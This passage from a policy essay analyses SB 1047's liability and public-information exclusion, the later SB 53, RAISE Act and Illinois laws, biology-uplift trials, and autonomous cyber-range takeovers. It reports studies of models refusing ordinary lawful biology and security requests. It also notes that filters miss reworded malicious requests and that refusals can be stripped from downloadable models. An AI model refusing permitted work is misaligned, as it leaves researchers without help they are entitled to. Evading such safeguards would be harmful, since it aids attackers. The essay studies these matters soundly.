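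Later trials of written and computer-based tasks found larger effects. Anthropic reported a small trial in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025), in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 percent. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (February 2026), Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of problems related to biosecurity. Novices who could use AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outscored experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

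*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) reports a different result from work in a real laboratory. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt five laboratory tasks with or without AI models. Four people with AI models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with five (6.6 percent) who had only the internet. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but no difference was statistically significant.

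Advice about laboratory work evidently doesn't give a beginner the skill to do it. This would matter to a court applying SB 1047, because the bill concerned harm that a model had materially enabled. A model could double the quality of an attacker's plan and still leave him unable to carry it out.

But the laboratory trial cannot show that the help was immaterial, because too few people finished for the researchers to detect a moderate effect. When they pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range excludes anything like a hundredfold improvement but not a twofold one, and the supporter and the critic might have disagreed in court about an improvement of that size.

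Models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, September 2026) treated the model as having reached the company's lower risk threshold for biology, which concerns known types of weapon. Anthropic judged that its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns new types, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump. Anthropic's thresholds determine which safeguards it applies, so its treatment of Opus 5.5 shows that it considers the risk serious but does not measure how many more attackers would succeed.

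None of these four trials made the comparison the bill required. Their control groups had the internet but no AI model. Under SB 1047, the control group should also have had the best model that the bill did not cover. If that model was nearly as good as the covered one, the measured uplift would have been close to zero, even if either model could have helped a novice a lot.

### Known facts and new ones

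The exclusion cannot apply when a model produces information nobody knew before, because there is no other source. For example, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method meant to resist quantum computers. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Experts had studied HAWK for two years without finding it, while the model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage.

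Nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems, so the discovery of an attack on it endangered no one. Its designers withdrew it the next day (PostQuantum.com, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, September 2026). If a model gave a criminal an equivalent attack on a method that banks or power companies rely on, the exclusion clearly would not cover that information.

Publication would then change the legal position, as it did for the hydrogen bomb article. A scientific paper is a source other than a covered model, even if a covered model made the discovery it describes. If another model later repeated the paper's contents, that information could therefore fall within the exclusion, provided that ordinary people could reasonably access it in the paper.

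The exclusion sensibly removes the information whose suppression would do the least for safety. But the information that remains includes original discoveries, which is a difficulty for the bill's defenders because the First Amendment does not protect facts less when they are new. The state's better argument is that an answer to one person planning an attack is not a scientific publication, whether or not the facts in it are new.

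Cyberattacks that a model carries out itself mostly avoid the problem. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) describes such a case. The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested the two OpenAI models on a simulated company network that it had hardened against attack, with no deliberately planted way in. Both models took over the network without human help in every run they completed, and they did original security research in the process. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The test was easier than a real attack in some respects, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were responding, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

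The exclusion would do little to protect the developer in an attack like this on a real power company. It covered harm from *information* that a model outputs, and here the harm would come from what the model did inside the network. That would be true even if every technique it used were in public manuals. In 2024 the dispute over the exclusion was mainly about what a model might tell people. For cyberattacks, at least, a growing share of the risk now comes from what models do, which the exclusion never covered.

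The exclusion limited only the harms that a developer had to test for and guard against. A company that published no safety protocol or skipped its audit would have broken the law whatever information its model could provide. But to collect a penalty, the state would have had to connect that breach to an injury or imminent threat, which would have been hard if the model had only repeated public information.

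### How later laws changed the wording

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, replaced "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk" and changed which information the definition excludes. New York and Illinois then adopted nearly the same definition, though New York's legislature had first passed a version closer to SB 1047.

| Law | Help with weapons | Help with cyberattacks | Sources for the public-information test | What the state can penalize |
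|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Any that materially enables mass casualties | Conducting the attack or giving precise instructions | Anything except covered models and their derivatives | Breach of safety duties, including reasonable care, and unreasonably risky release |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed (2025) | Any that materially enables the harm | Only attacks with no meaningful human intervention | No such test | Breach of safety duties and unreasonably risky release |
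| SB 53, and the RAISE Act as amended | "Expert-level assistance" | Only attacks with no meaningful human oversight | Anything except foundation models | Failures to publish, report, tell the truth or follow the company's own safety framework |

According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), SB 53 covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It replaces SB 1047's undefined "mass casualties" with these figures and has no catch-all clause. It also drops instructions for cyberattacks, so it doesn't cover a model's advice that a human hacker follows to break into a power company. SB 53 still covers information about weapons, but "expert-level assistance" is a clearer test than SB 1047's "materially enable", because a court can compare the help with what an expert would provide.

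The public-information test now refers to information available "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model of any size. This keeps the baseline from rising, since a small chatbot no longer counts as another source. It also matches the trials, which compared people using AI with people using the internet. But the new wording largely supports the critic on clear explanations. If a model turns scattered papers into a plain step-by-step explanation, nothing in a substantially similar form may exist elsewhere, in which case the information would count toward catastrophic risk.

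SB 53 could have a narrower exclusion because much less liability depends on it. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation from a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, but only for the failures listed in the table. *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, contrasts SB 53 with SB 1047 and concludes that SB 53 "does not impose downstream liability". The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that an earlier version of SB 53 prescribed no particular standards for companies' safety plans.

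A developer could still be penalized indirectly for its model's answers. If its published framework promises certain safeguards against helping with weapons, and the developer fails to maintain them, the state can penalize it for breaking that promise. This resembles *Cohen v. Cowles Media*, in which a newspaper was held liable for breaking a promise it had chosen to make. The comparison is imperfect because SB 53 requires large developers to have a framework, but each company decides how much to promise, and a cautious one may promise little.

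SB 53 kept the other weakness of SB 1047's threshold. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, so many of the Claude models that Anthropic described would fall outside it. But the law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend any needed changes to the definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

The first version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) had no public-information exclusion. Instead, it attributed harm inflicted by a human attacker to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in causing the harm, the attacker's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Releasing a model that repeated a textbook would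 usually not have met the first condition. A jury would have decided that on the facts, without having to define "information" or an "ordinary person". The bill also banned unreasonably risky releases, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments in March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. Gluck (2026) points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that they removed the language about substantial factors and probable consequences, which left a broader standard. This adds little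 burden for developers, however, because the amended text published by the New York State Senate does not ban risky releases. The amendments also lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's version, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The text the state senate sent to the house, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has California's definition and exclusion and adds yearly outside audits from 2028. In October, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) called mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

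None of the three laws replaces ordinary injury law. The California and New York statutes expressly preserve existing remedies, and the Legal Examiner explains that people in Illinois can still sue for negligence or over a defective product, though not under SB 315 itself. A victim who does so doesn't have to meet the 10^26 threshold, and the developer gets no automatic exclusion for public information. The developer would have to argue that the attacker could have found the same information elsewhere, so the model did not cause the harm.

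### The Illinois bill to limit liability

Another 2026 Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), would have cut back those ordinary lawsuits by protecting the developer of a very large model from liability for "critical harms" it did not cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would also have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report. It could skip these steps for a model it did not expect to be materially riskier than one it had already evaluated. It could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety rules for such models or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models.

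Illinois's SB 3444 borrows much of SB 1047's language. It defines critical harms as those that a model "caused or materially enabled", with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. It has no public-information exclusion, which favors developers because the bill limits liability, so a broader definition of critical harm blocks more lawsuits. A broad reading of "materially enabled" would also protect developers under SB 3444, although it would have increased their legal risk under SB 1047.

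OpenAI supported Illinois's SB 3444, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, which described this as a shift from mostly opposing restrictive bills. SB 1047's opponents could have drawn a recklessness standard from *Counterman* for cases about speech, but SB 3444 would apply that standard to every kind of critical harm. A company whose carelessness led its agent to shut down a power grid would get the same protection as one whose chatbot had answered a question, although the agent's attack would involve hardly any speech.

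Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records that the senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times, then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May. A rival proposal, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, took the opposite approach as introduced. It combined SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, including its stricter test for public information, with a ban like SB 1047's on using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Under that version, a developer could not have pointed to smaller chatbots that gave the same answers.

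## Whether the liability would have discouraged lawful speech

Even when a law exempts harmless information, fear of liability can lead companies to withhold more than the law requires. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, and the Supreme Court protected the bookseller in *Smith v. California* largely to prevent it. Opponents of SB 1047 could argue that AI developers would likewise withhold lawful answers about biology, chemistry and computer security.

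### Why a company might refuse too much

Volokh argues that a company will publish too little if it is liable for all the harm its information does but isn't paid for all the good. This applies to chatbots as well. If a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner ask the same question, the developer has a reason to refuse both, even if answering both would do more good than harm.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan uses this problem to argue against strict liability for AI developers. His example is questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If a developer had to pay whenever someone used the answer for self-harm, it might make its model "clam up" far more often than is desirable. Some scholars reply that the government could keep strict liability and subsidize AI for its wider benefits. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy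 would not change how a developer handles any particular kind of question, because each risky answer would still expose it to the same cost.

Suppose, for example, that answering a certain kind of laboratory question earns a company $20,000 a year and is worth $2 million a year to the people who ask. Suppose it also adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that does $500 million in harm. The expected harm is $50,000 a year. A company that always had to pay for the harm would lose an average of $30,000 a year by answering, so it would refuse, even though the answers do far more good than harm.

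The researcher could do little about this. She would get a hearing if the state prosecuted her for something she had said, but she has no right to one when a company's software refuses her request, because the Constitution does not bind private companies. The American Enterprise Institute article *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs* therefore argues that part of the constitutional injury falls on "the user who is denied information she sought," and that courts and legislators should weigh this loss when they consider liability.

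### What the bill's critics meant by a chilling effect

Most opponents who warned of a "chilling effect" in 2024 were not talking about the liability's effect on lawful speech. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* warned of a "chilling effect on AI research and development". CalChamber, the California Chamber of Commerce's news service, reported that academic AI researchers from nine universities and campuses had complained of chilling effects on the release of open-source models. Andreessen Horowitz's warning was about the perjury provision. All three warnings were responses to earlier drafts of the bill.

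Slower research and investment would be a real drawback, but many taxes and safety rules slow an industry without raising a free-speech question. The First Amendment argument depends on the narrower claim that people would lose lawful information.

The law professor Jess Miers came somewhat closer in Techdirt's *SB 1047*, posted while the bill was on Newsom's desk. She feared constant legal worry "chilling progress", and she argued separately that writing code is protected expression. She also thought mandatory reporting would make companies less open about flaws, and some might try not to find them. Parts of her post described provisions the legislature had already dropped. Her point about reporting concerns what a company says about its own safety work, and would apply even if a chatbot answered every question.

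### What a violation would have cost

The size of the chilling effect would have depended partly on how much a developer stood to lose. SB 1047 tied its main civil penalty to the cost of the computing power used for training.

| Cost of training compute | Maximum for a first violation | Maximum for each later violation | First penalty as a share of $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | $30 million | 2% |
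| $500 million | $50 million | $150 million | 10% |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $300 million | 20% |

The last column uses $500 million because that was the bill's minimum for property damage from a cyberattack or a crime by a model. For a model at the $100 million threshold, even the maximum penalty for a later violation was only 6 percent of that amount, though Andreessen Horowitz called the penalties "massive". Four separate violations, however, could have cost a developer as much as its training compute. AGORA's copy of the bill capped penalties on auditors and computing-cluster operators at $10 million for related violations but set no similar limit for developers.

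Damages had no cap, though the bill did not say whose losses the Attorney General could recover. If a court awarded damages for all the losses from a $500 million attack, they would be 50 times the penalty for a first violation on a $100 million model. A court could also have held affiliated companies jointly liable if they had unreasonably arranged their corporate structure to avoid paying.

Damages would have given companies more reason to refuse questions than the penalty would have. The penalty did not grow with the harm, and a company could largely avoid it by doing the required testing, documentation and audits. In the example above, a $10 million penalty would add $1,000 a year to the expected cost of answering, while damages would add $50,000.

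Victims could already seek damages under ordinary negligence law, so SB 1047 could have increased the chilling effect on lawful speech only through what it added to that law, mainly an established duty of care and the state as a plaintiff.

### How reasonable care changes the calculation

Defenders of the bill can answer that Ramakrishnan's objection applies to strict liability, while SB 1047 mostly required reasonable care. Negligence law weighs the benefits of an activity as well as its risks. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the loss multiplied by its size. In the example, refusing would sacrifice answers worth $2 million to avoid an expected loss of $50,000. Reasonable care would not require the company to refuse, so it could answer and keep its $20,000.

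Ramakrishnan defends a negligence standard partly for this reason. If a developer is liable only when its decision to answer was unjustified, its interest matches the public's.

The match is exact only if courts make no mistakes. A jury that has just heard from the victims of an attack may give little weight to thousands of useful answers given to people outside the courtroom. In the example, the company would stop answering if it thought it had more than a 40 percent chance of losing a case it should win, because 40 percent of $50,000 is the $20,000 it earns. Lawyers' fees would lower that threshold. In an extract on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh makes a similar point about libel by chatbots, writing that negligence would balance loss against gain in theory but could be so unpredictable that many companies would restrict their models too much.

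The bill could have done more to reassure developers. None of its four considerations for judging reasonable care mentioned a model's usefulness. A court would probably have considered usefulness anyway, because judging whether a risk is "unreasonable" normally involves weighing it against benefits, but a cautious company's lawyers might not have relied on that.

Judges can also protect speech from negligence suits by ruling that the defendant owed no duty. Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, examined this approach in her 2023 essay "Negligent AI Speech", published in the *Journal of Free Speech Law*. Its introduction explains that a claim without a duty fails early, even if the plaintiff could prove carelessness and injury. Margot Kaminski, reviewing the essay for Jotwell, reports that Bambauer had "little doubt" that free-speech protections cover AI output. But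 Bambauer also thought that the First Amendment gives nothing like absolute immunity, especially against negligence claims for physical harm.

Bambauer distinguished cases in which a user is hurt by relying on an AI's answer from cases in which a user hurts somebody else. SB 1047 was mainly concerned with the second kind. She compared the developer to a book publisher, a stranger, a professional adviser and the parent of a "wandering precocious" child, among others. Under the parent comparison, a court would ask what the developer had done to find and reduce recurring dangers, much as it would have under SB 1047. But she concluded that courts should start by treating AI output like Google search results or mass media, according to *Negligent AI Speech*, a summary of her essay by the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications. On that presumption, a developer would usually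 owe no duty.

She was not confident that existing duty rules would work well, and thought they could deter too much, too little, or both, depending on the comparison a court chose. She noted that careless online speech comes from billions of people, while careless AI speech comes from a few rich companies that make attractive defendants.

SB 1047 would have imposed a duty of care on developers, so in the state's suits they would have lost the earliest and cheapest way out of a case, which is to argue that they owed no duty. They could still have asked a judge to rule that no reasonable jury could find them careless. The bill partly made up for this by letting only the Attorney General sue under it. The Attorney General could have declined to sue over a useful answer that one person misused, and companies would not have faced thousands of private suits under the bill.

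### What models refuse today

Developers already turn away a good deal of lawful work in biology. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, May 2026) tested 19 models with 141 requests for help with protein design. The requests came in groups of three, which posed the same kind of task about an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and a protein from a toxin or a tightly controlled organism.

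Refusal rates for the ordinary human proteins varied widely. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5 percent of these harmless requests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 57.9 percent. Three other Claude models refused about a third, and none of the remaining 13 models refused more than 6 percent. The previous version of Opus had refused only 33.3 percent, and both versions refused every request in the riskiest group, so the extra refusals brought no gain in safety on this test. xAI's Grok 4.20 separated the two groups better, refusing 3 percent of the harmless requests and 81.7 percent of the riskiest.

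Refusals can also stop the wrong people. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) reports that models refused between 7 and 74 percent of routine life-science tasks, but between 1 and 62 percent of tasks designed to imitate a malicious user. Most refusals came from the provider's filter, a separate system that blocks requests before the model processes them. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40 percent of the routine tasks, while the model declined only 4 percent. The filters seem to have reacted mainly to wording, and the testers had written the malicious tasks to avoid obvious warning words. If a law leads companies to tighten filters like these, honest researchers who write plainly will lose answers that a careful attacker may still get.

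Claude Fable 5 also refused standard medical-exam questions on anatomy and physiology, and textbook cases of inherited metabolic disease, according to *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026). Anthropic says its biology and chemistry filter targets content that could help malicious actors and affects fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. The refusal rates in the study were well above that, but the researchers could not tell whether the filter caused the refusals.

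Companies' own averages are much lower. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that filters aimed at chemical weapons had raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and in January 2026 that a newer system refused 0.05 percent of such traffic. These averages include requests for help with spreadsheets and letters, so a filter that refuses one request in 2,000 overall could still refuse most of a protein engineer's requests.

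Meta's researchers found in 2024 that all but one of the models they tested refused fewer than 15 percent of harmless but risky-sounding questions about computer security. The exception, a Meta coding model, refused 70 percent.

Scientists complain that a refusal can do more damage than a poor answer. Weidener and colleagues point out that when a model runs a chain of design tools, one refusal ends the whole job. They cite another protein-design test in which three of six leading models refused every task.

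*BioTIER* (2026) is more encouraging. Most of the 52 models it covers answered the large majority of harmless biology questions, and it found that a model can refuse more high-risk requests without refusing more ordinary ones. Over-refusal therefore depends partly on how well a company builds its safeguards, and a court applying a standard of reasonable care could take a crude filter into account. But SB 1047 would have given nobody a legal claim against a company for withholding a useful answer.

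Companies have tried to reduce the loss by giving some people more access than others. Ramakrishnan describes Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme OpenAI introduced in February 2026. Users can verify their identity to do potentially risky security work, companies can apply for whole teams, and some researchers can ask to join an invitation-only group. Anthropic answers some sensitive questions to Claude Fable 5 with a less capable model, so the user gets a weaker reply instead of none. Programmes like OpenAI's suit a security engineer at a bank better than a student, a hobbyist or somebody who wants to stay anonymous. Rejected applicants have no legal right to join.

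### How much the bill would have added

All these refusals happened without SB 1047, which is the strongest evidence that the bill would have made little difference. Weidener and colleagues found no sign that a developer's country predicted its models' refusals. Some American models refused none of the harmless requests and others refused as many as three quarters, although their developers were subject to much the same law, so company policy evidently explains more of the variation than legal risk does. A company that already restricts dangerous answers heavily would have had little reason to restrict more because of SB 1047.

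The effect could have been larger on lenient companies. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests that any careful model should refuse, and ran each one five times. Models from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek each refused only one of the 75 attempts. A duty of care would have pushed the developers of large models with similar records toward stronger safeguards, which was the bill's purpose, but those safeguards would probably have blocked some harmless answers too. When one model refuses a researcher's request, she can now usually try another. If every large developer became cautious at once, she would have to rely on models below the bill's threshold.

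Some voluntary caution may also be a response to the law. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which Ramakrishnan quotes, says that users should not get "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability". The company would have little reason to warn against this if it thought fear of liability did not affect models' answers.

Liability can also push companies toward answering. *Defensive AI* (Gringras, 2026) argues that a company could be liable for leaving out medical information that a patient needed. It draws on a study by Gringras, which found that six leading models withheld critical information from laypeople but gave it to anyone who sounded like a physician. If courts accepted this theory, companies would also risk liability for refusing to answer. The theory would rarely help the vaccine researcher, though, because a scientist who cannot get an answer about a virus usually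 has no physical injury to sue over.

### What websites removed after FOSTA

An earlier law shows how companies may respond when a small part of their business suddenly becomes risky. In 2018 Congress passed FOSTA, a law against online sex trafficking. It criminalized running a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, and it removed some of the protection that Section 230 had given websites.

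The classified-ad site Craigslist closed its American personal ads within two days of the Senate's vote, before the president had signed the bill. It said that "any tool or service can be misused" and that it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. Reddit banned several forums at about the same time. Eric Koszyk, a licensed massage therapist, lost the Craigslist section where he had advertised his lawful business.

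Koszyk and others challenged FOSTA. A federal appeals court let their suit proceed in 2020, so people who lose a platform because of a law can sometimes contest the law, even though they cannot make the company reverse its decision. In 2023, five years after Craigslist removed its personal ads, the court upheld FOSTA, reading the new crime narrowly as a form of aiding and abetting prostitution. According to the Government Accountability Office, federal prosecutors had used the new crime in only one case by early 2021.

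Craigslist's response to FOSTA is good evidence for SB 1047's opponents, because Craigslist removed lawful speech even though FOSTA's new crime required intent, while SB 1047 required only carelessness. The decision also fits the argument about costs and benefits, since the personal ads were free to post and almost all of their value went to the people who used them.

In other ways FOSTA was more frightening than SB 1047. Website owners faced up to ten years in prison, state prosecutions and private suits, while AI developers under SB 1047 faced a civil suit by one official, mainly over their handling of catastrophic risks. AI companies also earn money from biologists and programmers, so they would lose customers by refusing too many of their questions. They would have less reason to answer free users, who bring in little or nothing and whose position would be closer to that of the people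 who used Craigslist's personal ads.

### Models that anyone can download

Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which support open AI development, wrote to Wiener on 8 August to object to the requirement of "reasonable assurance". They argued that the makers of open, downloadable models could not control what users do, at least without harming rights such as privacy, just as the maker of a word processor cannot guarantee that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. A week later, the legislature replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care".

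The change answered much of their complaint about guarantees, but a developer of downloadable models would still have had fewer options than a company that runs its own chatbot. A chatbot company can refuse one question and answer the next. Once people can download a model, they can remove its refusals, so the developer's main choice is whether to release it. If fear of liability led a developer to keep a model private, the public would lose every lawful use that depended on having a copy, including independent safety research.

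Reasonable care could have taken those benefits into account. Ramakrishnan argues that once many developers have models with strong hacking abilities, releasing another one openly may help defenders more than attackers, and that negligence law, unlike strict liability, can account for this. He also describes a middle course in which a developer gives the full model to trusted researchers and companies and lets everyone else use it only through the developer's own servers. The bill would have allowed this unless the remaining risk was unreasonable. But this arrangement would have been of little use to the small firms and independent programmers for whom the three organizations were writing, because they rely on models they can download without permission.
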